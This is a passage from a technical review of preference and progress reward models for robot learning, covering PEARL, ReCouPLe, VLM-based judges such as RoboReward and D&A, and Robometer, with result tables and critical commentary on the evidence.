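| Source → target | Label accuracy | Success, scripted labels | Success, transferred labels, ordinary reward | Success, transferred labels, reward distribution |
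| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Button Press → Window Open | 87.0% | 89.2% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| Button Press → Door Close | 78.0% | 94.8% | 59.6% | 78.4% |
| Button Press → Drawer Open | 76.6% | 96.6% | 80.8% | 84.0% |
| Button Press → Sweep Into | 69.5% | 86.0% | 77.2% | 80.0% |
| Faucet Close → Window Open | 87.0% | 89.2% | 84.8% | 88.8% |
| Faucet Close → Door Close | 72.0% | 94.8% | 72.8% | 86.4% |
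| Faucet Close → Drawer Open | 77.0% | 96.6% | 79.2% | 90.8% |
| Faucet Close → Sweep Into | 68.4% | 86.0% | 71.6% | 75.2% |
| Square → Can | 70.0% | 35.6% | 32.8% | 34.8% |
| Square → Lift | 63.2% | 68.8% | 62.0% | 74.4% |
| Average | 74.9% | 83.8% | 71.2% | 78.1% |

Although a quarter of the labels are wrong, the success rate with the reward distribution is only about six points lower than with scripted labels. The distribution beats the ordinary reward on all ten pairs, but individual results vary widely between seeds. From Button Press to Door Close, the ordinary reward has a standard deviation of 49 points, so some runs mostly succeeded and others mostly failed.

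Liu and colleagues also flipped 10% to 30% of scripted labels at random. The reward distribution again gave better policies, especially when more labels were flipped. Matching errors could be harder to tolerate than random flips, because one reversed match makes several labels wrong at once.

Copying labels by direct similarity between source and target trajectories gave 38.1% success on Meta-World, while PEARL's matching gave 76.5% with the same ordinary reward model. Poor labels clearly produce poor policies on these datasets, unlike on VLP's Faucet Close.

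The choice of source task hardly affects label accuracy. Button Press and Faucet Close give the same accuracy for Window Open, and nearly the same for Drawer Open and Sweep Into. Using 8 or 16 source trajectories instead of 4 changes accuracy by at most two points. PEARL therefore seems to transfer little that is specific to pressing buttons or closing faucets. The source may serve mainly as a template for how good attempts differ from random ones.

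On Meta-World, Liu and colleagues took the target recordings from an agent that had practised the target task with 2,000 to 8,000 scripted preference labels. The final policy doesn't use those labels, but they helped produce the useful behaviour in the recordings. Someone starting a new task would need another source of such behaviour.

### When the match is backwards

With two expert and two random source trajectories, the main decision is which target cluster to match with the experts. Let a be the distance between the two experts, b the distance between the two random trajectories, and a′ and b′ the distances within the two target clusters. If all distances between clusters are equal within each task, matching the experts to the first target cluster is cheaper than the reverse when

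(a − b)(a′ − b′) > 0

PEARL matches the tighter source group with the tighter target group. This works if, in both tasks, expert attempts resemble one another more than random ones do. But a half-trained robot might fail in the same way every time, say by pressing against the window frame, while its successes vary with the window's position. The failures would then form the tighter cluster, and PEARL would label them as better.

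Distances between recordings also don't show which way a motion runs. Playing every target recording backwards leaves the distances between them unchanged, so PEARL would rank a set of window openings and the reversed set, of closings, in the same way. Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, saw a related failure when they used the Gromov-Wasserstein distance to make one simulated body imitate another. A two-legged walker imitating a running cheetah moved forwards with some random seeds and backwards with others, because the two motions are mirror images with the same internal distances.

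An instruction can specify the direction, because "open the window" and "close the window" are different inputs. A language-conditioned model can also score a single new video, whereas PEARL needs both a set of target trajectories and labelled source trajectories when it assigns labels. PEARL also requires both tasks to have the same action space and becomes slow with high-dimensional inputs such as images, but it needs far less source data than VLP.

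Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, try to make matching more reliable by first learning a representation in which preferences from different tasks look alike. They train it on 100 human labels per source task and match differences between pairs of trajectories instead of whole trajectories. Policies trained in simulation with PrefO2O and then run on a real robot arm succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts at stacking cubes and 6 of 10 at pick-and-place, compared with 2 and 1 for policies trained with an adapted version of PEARL.

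In the learned representation, the direction that separates preferred from rejected behaviour correlates most strongly with progress towards the object, then with a direct path, and more weakly with smooth movement. These qualities are useful in many tasks, but none of them determines which way the window should move. Wang and colleagues leave open how to transfer preferences that depend on a kind of behaviour absent from every source task.

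Naming the property to transfer avoids some of this ambiguity. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions such as "Did the robot grasp the object low or high?" On new simulated tasks, the model answered correctly for 96.4% of demonstrations. The method needs demonstrations of the new task and a fixed list of properties, and it doesn't rank one grasp above the other.

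### Causal confusion

An ordinary comparison records which attempt a person preferred, but not why. Suppose a person wants a robot to pick up a large box, and in every training pair the large box is red and the small one is blue. A reward for redness fits the labels as well as a reward for size. If the model learns to reward redness and the colours are later swapped, it will reward picking up the small box. Rewarding a feature that merely accompanies the preferred behaviour is called causal confusion.

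The problem also arises without comparisons. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites a video game, CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right. Agents trained on it can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that irrelevant features, noisy labels and incomplete observations can all make preference models more prone to such errors. Policies trained on the wrong reward moved towards behaviour unlike the training data, where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low.

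### Dividing the score by a stated reason

ReCouPLe gives a trajectory τ the score

r = φ(τ) · θ

where φ(τ) is a list of numbers computed by a trainable network, and θ is the embedding of the task description, a list of the same length from a frozen language model. The reason has an embedding ψ from the same language model. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part along ψ and a part at right angles to it:

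φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ  and  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The score splits the same way, into r∥ = φ∥ · θ and r⊥ = φ⊥ · θ. In the following two-dimensional example, ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.8, 0.6). The first number in each representation tracks size, and the second tracks redness.

| Cube picked up | φ | r∥ | r⊥ | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large red | (0.2, 1.0) | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Small blue | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
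| Large blue | (0.2, 0) | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Small red | (0, 1.0) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

This model ranks the training pair (the first two rows) correctly and the colour-swapped pair wrongly. The ordinary comparison loss on the training pair is 0.38, and training could lower it by increasing the weight on redness. ReCouPLe instead applies the comparison loss to r∥ alone. That loss is 0.62, and it falls only if the gap along the reason's direction grows.

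A second term controls r⊥. In one version, it is the squared difference between the two trajectories' r⊥ scores, here 0.36, so training pushes the two scores together. The other version only encourages the gap in r∥ to exceed the gap in r⊥, and adds an ordinary comparison loss on the total score. Hwang and colleagues expect this looser version to suit data where the trajectories differ in several relevant ways. Both versions also include a penalty if r∥ makes up too much of the total score.

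The reasons are needed only for training. At test time, the model computes the full score, φ · θ, from a trajectory and a task description.

### Swapping the colours

Hwang and colleagues tested this in a modified ManiSkill simulator with four tasks: picking, pushing, placing and pulling the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling, and always blue for pushing and placing. Every comparison came with the reason that "the cube is larger". For the test, they swapped the colours.

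With image inputs and training on a single task, the ordinary preference model's accuracy on pulling fell from 100% to 5.3% when the colours swapped, because it had learned to follow colour almost perfectly. The table shows accuracy after the swap for models trained on several tasks, averaged over the tasks and three seeds. The auxiliary-loss model uses reasons more simply, adding a loss that raises the preferred trajectory's score along ψ but does not constrain the rest.

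| Model | Two tasks, state inputs | Four tasks, state inputs | Two tasks, images | Four tasks, images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons only | 71.0% | 86.4% | 42.0% | 70.5% |
| Reasons as an auxiliary loss | 71.0% | 85.0% | 55.2% | 88.9% |
| ReCouPLe, equal r⊥ | 88.0% | 87.8% | 84.7% | 98.5% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 72.0% | 81.9% | 68.0% | 98.5% |

The gains are large with images, where colour is easy to detect. With state inputs, which list each cube's size and colour directly, the equal-r⊥ version gains 17 points with two tasks but about one point with four tasks. Removing the constraint on r⊥ cut its four-task accuracy from 87.8% to 74.5%, so most of the protection comes from limiting what the rest of the representation can contribute.

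The meaning of the reason may not matter here. Every comparison has the same reason, so within the picking task, training could place redness along ψ just as easily as size. Sharing ψ across tasks makes that harder, because red is preferred in one task and blue in another, while larger is preferred in both. A meaningless sentence attached to every comparison might work as well, so repeating the experiment with one would be a useful control. Replacing the reason with 16 paraphrases raised accuracy on picking from 82.0% to 86.7%, but the paraphrases also share a meaning, so this doesn't show whether the meaning matters.

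A Meta-World test with varied reasons is more informative. Hwang and colleagues made the floor colour predict the winner while training on Push and Push-Wall, then reversed the relationship. The model trained only on comparisons had accuracies of 36.7% and 22.7%, while the looser version of ReCouPLe had accuracies of 79.3% and 90.0%.

### From three tasks to a fourth

The transfer experiment trains on three Meta-World tasks: Push, Push-Wall and Pick-Place-Wall. In the wall tasks, the robot has to get a puck past an obstacle. The held-out task is Pick-Place, which has no wall. Each training task has 2,000 comparisons, and a program labels each one and gives a reason. The reason is one component of the simulator's reward, such as grasping or lifting, which the program picks at random, favouring components where the winner had a larger lead. For example, if grasping and lifting are the only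 components, and the winner leads by 1.0 on grasping and is level on lifting, the program gives grasping as the reason 73% of the time.

| Model | Push | Push-Wall | Pick-Place-Wall | Pick-Place (held out) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons only | 87.3% | 89.3% | 57.7% | 54.7% |
| Reasons as an auxiliary loss | 87.0% | 90.0% | 64.7% | 55.3% |
| ReCouPLe, equal r⊥ | 86.3% | 84.3% | 65.0% | 66.3% |
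| ReCouPLe, looser version | 89.3% | 82.3% | 65.7% | 62.7% |

These are averages over three seeds, with 100 test pairs per task. If the seeds share those pairs, an accuracy of 66.3% has a standard error of about 4.7 points. That accuracy is well above chance, but its 11.6-point lead over the model trained on comparisons alone is only moderate evidence of an improvement. No model does well on Pick-Place-Wall, even after training on it. The figures aren't comparable with VLP's 97%, because the segments in these pairs were drawn at random rather than from separate clusters.

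Hwang and colleagues then used each model's rewards to train policies on recorded Pick-Place attempts, again with three seeds. Policies trained with either version of ReCouPLe succeeded more often than those trained with the alternatives, an improvement Hwang and colleagues describe as up to twofold. Reward accuracy and policy success correlated at 0.92 across their Meta-World results, but these cover only one held-out task and four kinds of reward model, so they are little evidence about other tasks.

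They suggest that ReCouPLe transfers by separating and recombining features of the training tasks, roughly as

Pick-Place-Wall − (Push-Wall − Push) ≈ Pick-Place

The bracket would isolate what the wall adds, and subtracting it would leave picking and placing without a wall. The score is φ · θ, so if the four task embeddings satisfied this relation, any trajectory's scores would too. But the model trained on comparisons alone uses the same scoring formula and task embeddings, and it reaches only 54.7%. Arithmetic on the task embeddings therefore can't explain ReCouPLe's advantage, which must come from how the reasons changed φ.

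A simpler explanation is that the reasons improved what the model learned from Pick-Place-Wall, and this carried over to Pick-Place, which is very similar. Two of the four reasons that apply to Pick-Place appear word for word in training: "lifts puck cleanly", from Pick-Place-Wall, and "finishes at goal spot", from all three tasks. The other two closely resemble reasons for Pick-Place-Wall. Training on Pick-Place-Wall alone would show whether the pushing tasks contribute anything. Holding out each of the four tasks in turn would show whether the relation also works in other cases, such as predicting Push-Wall from the other three.

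Without those tests, three training tasks and one closely related task are too few to establish recombination. The results give some support to the narrower claim that reasons can help a model trained on placing a puck past a wall to judge the same task without the wall.

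## General vision-language models as judges: RL-VLM-F and RoboReward

VLP and ReCouPLe learn to judge attempts from a limited set of robot tasks, so their accuracy on a new task depends on how closely it resembles those. A VLM pretrained on images and text from the internet has training data that already includes many drawers and many ways of asking someone to open one. If it can judge attempts correctly, nobody needs to train a preference model for robotics. CLIP was a poor judge in VLP's tests, but it only matches images with captions, whereas newer VLMs can compare several images and answer questions about them. Liu and colleagues used one of these, GPT-4V, to reword VLP's instructions, but didn't test it as a judge.

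### Asking which image is closer to the goal

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, used a VLM to label comparisons while a policy was still learning. The policy and a small reward network start out random, and the method repeats three steps:

1. The policy practises in a simulator, which saves images of what happens.
2. A program draws random pairs of these images and asks the VLM which one is closer to the goal.
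3. The reward network trains on the answers with the Bradley-Terry loss, then rescores all the earlier practice.

RL-VLM-F prompts the VLM twice for each pair of images. The first prompt shows both images and asks what each contains and whether they differ in achieving the goal, such as "to open the drawer". The second repeats the VLM's written answer and asks for a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, and −1 if the answer is inconclusive or finds no difference. RL-VLM-F discards pairs labelled −1. Only the goal description changes from task to task. Asking for the label in a single prompt gave worse policies on three of four tasks.

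The seven test tasks include balancing a pole, opening a drawer, sweeping a cube into a hole, folding a cloth and moving a glass of water. RL-VLM-F beat CLIP-based rewards on all seven and matched or beat scripted labels on six. It also beat a version that asked the VLM to score single images from 0 to 1. For the drawer task, the VLM probably gave most images a 0, and the reward network learned to output 0 everywhere. Comparisons avoid this problem because one image can be closer to the goal even when both are far from it.

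The VLM was right more often than wrong on every task, and most accurate when the two images showed very different amounts of progress. To make the Meta-World images easier to judge, the researchers made the robot transparent, centred the camera on the object and started the gripper close to it. They allowed up to 20,000 questions, or 40,000 prompts, for each of these tasks.

RL-VLM-F's generality comes entirely from the VLM. The reward network has no instruction input, so every new task needs new labels and a new network. Wang and colleagues tried only one goal description per task. The one for sweeping, "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole", is closer to a formula than to an ordinary request. Their results show that a VLM can judge several kinds of task, but not that its judgments would hold if the goals were reworded.

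### Ranking several images at once

Later work changed how the VLM's feedback is collected or used. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) drops the reward network and trains the policy directly on the VLM's preferences. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) keeps the reward network but has the VLM rank three to five images at a time.

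They fit the rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best image from the whole set, then the best of those that remain. For three images ranked in the order 1, 2, 3, with scores r₁, r₂ and r₃,

P(1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3) = [exp r₁ / (exp r₁ + exp r₂ + exp r₃)] × [exp r₂ / (exp r₂ + exp r₃)]

If three images have scores of 1.2, 0.2 and −0.8, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. With two images, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Five images have 120 possible orders, so one ranking can provide up to 6.9 bits of information, compared with up to 1 bit for a pair.

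These experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, as the VLM. The table gives average Meta-World success over five seeds. The oracle baseline doesn't depend on the VLM.

| Supervision | VLM calls | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs, two prompts (RL-VLM-F) | 1,456 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Pairs, one prompt | 728 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings of three | 728 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
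| Rankings of four | 728 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of five | 728 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Oracle baseline | none | 86% | 100% | 88% |

The extra information in a ranking did not clearly improve performance. Many of the standard errors are between 10 and 20 points, and the best ranking size differs between tasks. Every VLM-based method fell far short of the oracle on closing the door and pressing the button, so the supervision probably limited performance there.

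Transferring a general model's judgment to new scenes also took effort. Katkuri and colleagues report needing several trials with different cameras to find tasks that worked, and the VLMs struggled with grasping. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, policies never succeeded even at reaching.

### RoboReward: grades and invented failures

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, released in January, took a middle course by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL on robot videos. Their model takes a video and an instruction and grades the final state from 1 to 5:

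- 1: nothing relevant to the goal has changed.
- 2: there is a small but insufficient change.
- 3: there is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet.
- 4: one minor requirement is unmet.
- 5: every requirement is met.

A simulated experiment guided this choice. Policies trained faster with learned progress rewards than with learned success-or-failure rewards, and five grades worked about as well as a continuous scale.

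Most of the 45,072 training examples are built from Open X-Embodiment demonstrations, which Lee and colleagues treated as successes and graded 5. The rest come from RoboArena, a collection of attempts by real robot policies that people scored for progress. The team created failures from the successful videos by changing either the instruction or the video's length.

For the invented (counterfactual) instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini describes a video and plans tasks that the robot's actions in it would complete only partly or not at all. A small language model then writes one instruction for each grade from 1 to 4. For example, if the robot puts a pepper into a pot on the stove, the video counts as no success for "clean the pot on the stove", but as partial progress for an instruction to put the pepper on the shelf, because the robot did handle the pepper.

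The invented instructions address a weakness of VLP's cross-task comparisons, which a model could often solve by checking whether a drawer was in view. These instructions refer to objects in the scene, so the model has to identify what the robot did with those objects.

Clipped videos keep the original instruction but end early, for example with the gripper around a drawer handle. Unlike ReWiND's reversed videos, clips show only motion that really happened. However, they show good attempts cut short, not failures such as a dropped cup or a jammed drawer.

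### How the labels are checked

GPT-5 mini checks each generated example using one frame per second of video. It rejects the example if the instruction doesn't fit the scene or the grade doesn't fit the rubric. For the test set, one person also watches each video and accepts or rejects its grade.

This procedure favours GPT-5 mini, which is also one of the models under test. Human annotators never see the generated examples that GPT-5 mini rejects, and for the rest they see its reasoning next to the video, which may influence them. GPT-5 mini ranks above both GPT-5 and the later GPT-5.2 on the resulting benchmark, and this selection may be part of the reason.

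An experiment with the smaller RoboReward model (4B) measures what the artificial failures contribute. Each figure is a mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and correct grades.

| Training data | Error over the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without clipped videos or invented instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

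The artificial failures greatly reduce the overall error but hardly change it on RoboArena, where the failures come from real policies. Without them, every Open X-Embodiment video in training has the top grade of 5, so a model could learn to give a 5 to any similar video. The same procedure also produces the low grades for both the training and test versions of those videos, so part of the improvement may come from learning its conventions. Training without RoboArena and testing on it would show whether artificial failures teach a model to recognise real ones.

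### RoboRewardBench in January 2026

The human-checked test set, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 examples in 23 subsets covering 14 types of robot. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on it, including their own two. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Overall error | RoboArena | Lowest and highest error on a subset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 | 0.100 to 1.394 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 | 0.158 to 1.592 |
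| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 | 0.211 to 1.366 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 | 0.330 to 1.933 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 | 0.283 to 1.789 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (before fine-tuning) | 0.892 | 0.847 | 0.420 to 1.423 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 | 0.300 to 2.070 |

If all five grades were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2. Several of these models do worse than that on their hardest subset.

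The top two models are nearly tied. GPT-5 mini has the lower error on 12 of the 23 subsets and RoboReward 8B on 11. The overall figure gives each subset equal weight, even though RoboArena has 1,000 examples and the smallest subset has 19. Weighting every example equally gives an error of about 0.70 for RoboReward 8B and 0.76 for GPT-5 mini.

Fine-tuning on robot data lowered the 8B model's error on 19 subsets but raised it on three. On Austin VIOLA, which shows a robot arm setting a table and making coffee, the error rose from 0.700 to 1.200, whereas Gemini 3 Flash, a general model, had an error of 0.100. On a subset showing a two-armed robot filmed from its own viewpoint, the error rose from 1.085 to 1.394. Because each subset has its own combination of robot, camera and tasks, these results don't show which of them caused the difficulty.

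Lee and colleagues kept the test's task descriptions out of training, but every subset in the test also supplied training videos, so the benchmark measures how well RoboReward handles new instructions for robots it saw in training. Some of the tasks may also be familiar, because two descriptions of the same task can differ by a word.

Unlike preference accuracy, this error depends on the absolute scores. If two videos deserve grades of 3 and 4, a model that answers 2 and 3 and a model that answers 4 and 3 both have an error of 1, but only the first puts the videos in the right order. Liang and colleagues also argue in Robometer that the five grades and the focus on the final frame favour larger general models.

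### Newer models, and better ways to ask them

By October 2026, different models held both top places. *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026), which describes a set of NVIDIA models for labelling robot data, reports the errors below and also gives Kendall's tau on 567 trajectories from the Robometer project. RoboReward's figures come from earlier publications and may reflect a different test set-up.

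| Model | Error on RoboRewardBench | Kendall's tau for ordering attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.400 | 0.720 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.554 | 0.823 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.470 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.682 | 0.635 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.780 | 0.642 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (Flora-Rewarder before fine-tuning) | 0.848 | 0.534 |

GPT-6 Astra, a general model, now beats RoboReward on both measures. Flora-Rewarder, which has robot training, grades attempts more accurately than Astra but orders them less accurately. One explanation is that robot training teaches a model the boundaries between the rubric's grades. In one example, a robot had to knock a bottle off a table but only toppled it. Flora-Rewarder gave the correct grade of 3, while Astra gave 1. A model that grades too strictly can still order attempts correctly, so general models may be better suited to labelling comparisons than to supplying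 absolute grades.

Astra's strictness doesn't extend to mistakes within an attempt. In an internal NVIDIA test that labelled every half-second of 40 recordings, Astra marked none of the failure steps as failures, while Flora-Rewarder found 53.3% of them but also wrongly marked about 11% of normal steps as failures. In one case, Astra described a falling component but didn't label it a failure, so the problem may again be its threshold for what counts as a failure.

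Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case, in *D&A*, for using general models without robot training. They argue that a VLM often fails because the instruction leads it to assume success. When they gave GPT-5.3 the instruction "unfold the shirt" and a video of a robot folding one, it wrote code that rewarded any change between frames.

D&A (Describe and Assess) separates describing what the robot did from judging it. One call to the VLM lists the objects in the scene at the level of detail the instruction requires. Another describes what the robot did, given that list but not the instruction. A final call defines success in words and scores the description against that definition. Without the list, the description may leave out the object that matters.

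With Gemini 3 Flash, D&A reached a Kendall's tau of 0.67 on the team's own benchmark of 54 recordings, 0.23 higher than with a plain prompt. Robometer reached 0.56 and RoboReward 0.43. The benefit is less clear with the strongest models. Memmel and colleagues report a tau of 0.714 for D&A with GPT-6 Astra on Robometer's ordering test, but Leng and colleagues got 0.823 with Astra without the describing step. The two teams used different frames and answer formats, and these choices evidently matter as much as the describing step.

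Hiding the instruction doesn't stop a model from misdescribing the video. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left a drawer closed. When Lee and colleagues, without naming the task, asked it to describe the video, its description still had the gripper closing around the handle and pulling.

### Do lower errors give better policies?

Lee and colleagues tested whether more accurate reward models produce better policies, using three simulated tasks from Robomimic. They took versions of a reward model from different stages of its training, measured each version's error on held-out attempts, and trained policies with each version. Accuracy and policy success had a correlation of 0.83. This is good evidence that more accurate rewards help when the reward model has trained on the task. But the versions all came from one type of model, so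 the result doesn't show whether a slightly higher score on RoboRewardBench would matter for a robot doing a different task.

They also trained policies on a real WidowX arm, with 20 test trials per result.

| Source of the reward | Put the toy monkey on the towel | Open the drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
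| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward's advantage over Gemini Robotics-ER is large, even though a success rate of 50% over 20 trials has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Neither task setting appeared in training, but RoboReward had trained on 3,826 examples from the same kind of arm. The reward model with the lower benchmark error also performed better here, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

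General models can also produce good policies. In Memmel and colleagues' experiment, a robot told to put the fruit in the bowl kept picking up an ice cream cone instead and succeeded 10% of the time. With D&A's rewards, success rose to 100% in about 90 minutes. With TOPReward, which uses a VLM's probability of answering "True" when asked whether a video matches the instruction, success was 5%. The fruit and the cone were in the same scene, so this is direct evidence that D&A used the instruction, though on only one task.

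Low error on fixed recordings doesn't guarantee that a model will work well as a reward. In *CriticHack*, all three policies trained with RoboReward-8B's scores learned to get higher scores, but they also handled the wrong object more often, even though RoboReward-8B had been trained on invented instructions.

### Cost, consistency and coverage

The cost of using a general model depends on how many judgments it has to make. RoboReward's real-robot runs lasted 6,000 steps, with up to 70 steps per attempt. If most attempts ran to the limit, each run needed only about 86 grades, few enough that even an expensive model could supply them. Cost matters more when labelling a large dataset. Leng and colleagues estimate that an hour of video costs $0.72 with FLORA and $88.49 with GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting, roughly 125 times as much. They measured this on captioning, so the ratio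 for rewards may differ. VLP is cheaper to run than any large VLM, but someone first has to collect graded attempts in the right domain.

VLP scores each option separately, which rules out circular preferences, but a VLM asked to compare pairs can produce them. Companies can also change the models behind their interfaces. Even for a fixed model, the published errors depend on the test set-up. *Robo2Process* (2026) reports an error of 0.996 for RoboReward 8B on RoboArena, while Lee and colleagues reported 0.768. RoboRewardBench also uses only one wording per example, so it doesn't test whether rephrasing the instruction changes the grade.

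General models cover a wider range of skills. Memmel and colleagues' benchmark includes measuring out exactly 16 grams of coffee beans and building a tower of five blocks, which require reading and counting as well as recognising movements. VLP's 45 training tasks don't teach these skills. D&A is weaker where success depends on something hard to put into words, such as an exact distance, because its final score depends on a written description. RoboReward avoids this by scoring the video directly, but it has only five grades, so two attempts can both earn a 5 even if one was much cleaner.

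## Robometer: comparisons added to progress labels at large scale

Robometer, which Liang and colleagues released in March 2026, learns from both progress labels and comparisons. Progress labels set the level of a reward but are hard to assign to failed attempts. Comparisons can rank those attempts, although they leave the level undetermined. The training data include more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, and a smaller experiment in simulation measures what the comparisons add on tasks absent from training.

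### One network, three predictions

Robometer starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, a pretrained VLM with about 4 billion parameters, from the same family as RoboReward's starting model. In training, it receives an instruction and eight frames from each of two videos. Using the same number of frames prevents the model from treating a video's length as a sign of quality. Three small networks, called heads, then make predictions from the VLM's internal representation:

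- The progress head estimates how far the task has advanced at each frame of the first video.
- The success head estimates the probability that the task is complete at each of those frames.
- The preference head predicts which of the two videos carries out the instruction better.

The loss has one term for each head:

L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ

If z is the preference head's output, L_pref is −log σ(z) when the first video is better and −log σ(−z) when the second is. This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, but z need not be the difference between two separate scores, because the network processes the second video with access to the first. The network can therefore compare details directly. Unlike VLP, it can also produce circular preferences.

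For progress, frame t of a T-frame demonstration has the target t/T, as in ReWiND. The head outputs probabilities for ten levels of progress instead of a single number, and a target that falls between two levels is split between them. If qₜᵢ is the target weight on level i at frame t, and pₜᵢ is the predicted probability of that level, then

L_prog = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ qₜᵢ log pₜᵢ

The progress estimate is the average of the levels, weighted by their predicted probabilities. L_succ is a binary cross-entropy for each frame, with a label of 1 once the task is complete and 0 before. It gives extra weight to the rarer label.

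When a robot learns from Robometer, the progress head supplies the reward. The success head can determine when an attempt ends, and the preference head is not needed. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* describes a version that returns one reward per video and doesn't implement preference training.

The progress estimates for the first video don't depend on the second, because the second comes later in the input. Comparisons can therefore affect the reward only by changing the weights that the three heads share. Most real failures have no progress target, so no term in the loss directly lowers their reward. Only experiments can show whether training the preference head on failures also improves the progress head.

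### Pairs from a million recordings

The training set, RBM-1M, has 1,059,370 entries. Some are different camera views or segments of the same recording. For example, 34,098 long recordings of one two-armed robot supply 216,911 entries. About 140,000 entries, or 13%, come from collections that mix successes with failures, and nearly three-quarters of those come from simulators.

Liang and colleagues form training pairs in three ways:

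- In a different-quality pair, both videos attempt the same instruction. A success beats a failure, or the attempt with the higher human score for partial completion wins.
- In a different-task pair, the program picks the instruction for one of the videos, and that video wins. The other video gets a progress target of zero throughout.
- In a rewound pair, a forward clip beats a version that runs backwards for part or all of its length. The progress targets fall as the video reverses.

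In half of the different-task pairs, both videos come from the same dataset, so the model can't always use the look of the laboratory to tell which video matches the instruction. In VLP's cross-task comparisons, the model could use the scene to tell the videos apart, because each Meta-World task has its own scene.

Comparisons also make some successful recordings easier to use. Operators often keep recording after the task is finished, so t/T is still below 1 when the task is completed. For most datasets, Liang and colleagues watched ten recordings, estimated when the task was usually complete, and gave later frames a progress target of 1. Where the delay varied too much, they used the recordings only for comparisons. One such dataset, from a two-armed mobile robot, has 108,118 entries.

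### Training on 40 tasks and testing on 90

The controlled experiment uses 1,709 successful demonstrations from four LIBERO suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), each with ten tasks. The test uses a sample of 8,262 successful and failed attempts at LIBERO-90 tasks.

Liang and colleagues trained one version of Robometer with progress labels alone and another with the preference loss added. Neither version's training data included failures, so the preference loss could use only different-task and rewound pairs. A third version added 1,929 failures to the training data. They repeated the comparison with RBM-1M, removing its failures for the first two versions, and tested on recordings from new real-world scenes. The table also includes an enlarged version of ReWiND's network, trained with preferences and failures.

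| Model | LIBERO-90: VOC | LIBERO-90: tau | LIBERO-90: success–failure gap | New scenes: VOC | New scenes: tau | New scenes: success–failure gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress labels only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Preferences added | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Failures also added | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| ReWiND's network | 0.48 | −0.14 | −0.02 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

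The success–failure gap is the average difference between the final rewards of successful and failed attempts, which tau doesn't capture.

If every LIBERO-90 comparison pairs a success with a failure and there are no ties, Robometer orders about 82% of pairs correctly with progress labels alone, 87% with preferences added, and 96% with failures added as well. Adding preferences removes nearly a third of the errors, and adding failures removes most of the rest. The test covers 90 tasks, compared with five for VLP.

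It's less clear how much of the first improvement comes from the preference loss. Rewound and mismatched videos also have progress targets, and Liang and colleagues don't specify whether they trained the progress-only version on these videos. If they didn't, some of the rise from 0.63 to 0.74 could come from learning that progress can fall or stay at zero, rather than from the comparisons. Training a progress-only model on exactly the same videos would settle this.

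### Why VOC can fall while ranking improves

On LIBERO-90, adding preferences raised tau but lowered VOC from 0.96 to 0.90. This can happen because VOC excludes failures and tau uses only the final reward.

Suppose a robot puts a bowl in a drawer in one video and drops it just outside in another. Two models score four frames of each:

| Model | Success | Failure | VOC | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
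| A | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1.00 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1.00 | 1.00 | tie |
| B | 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.89 | correct |

Model A's score rises perfectly steadily but reaches the maximum for both attempts. Model B's score rises only once the bowl lands in the drawer, which makes its rewards less linear but much more useful. Training on progress labels alone tends to produce a model like A, because every training video ends in success.

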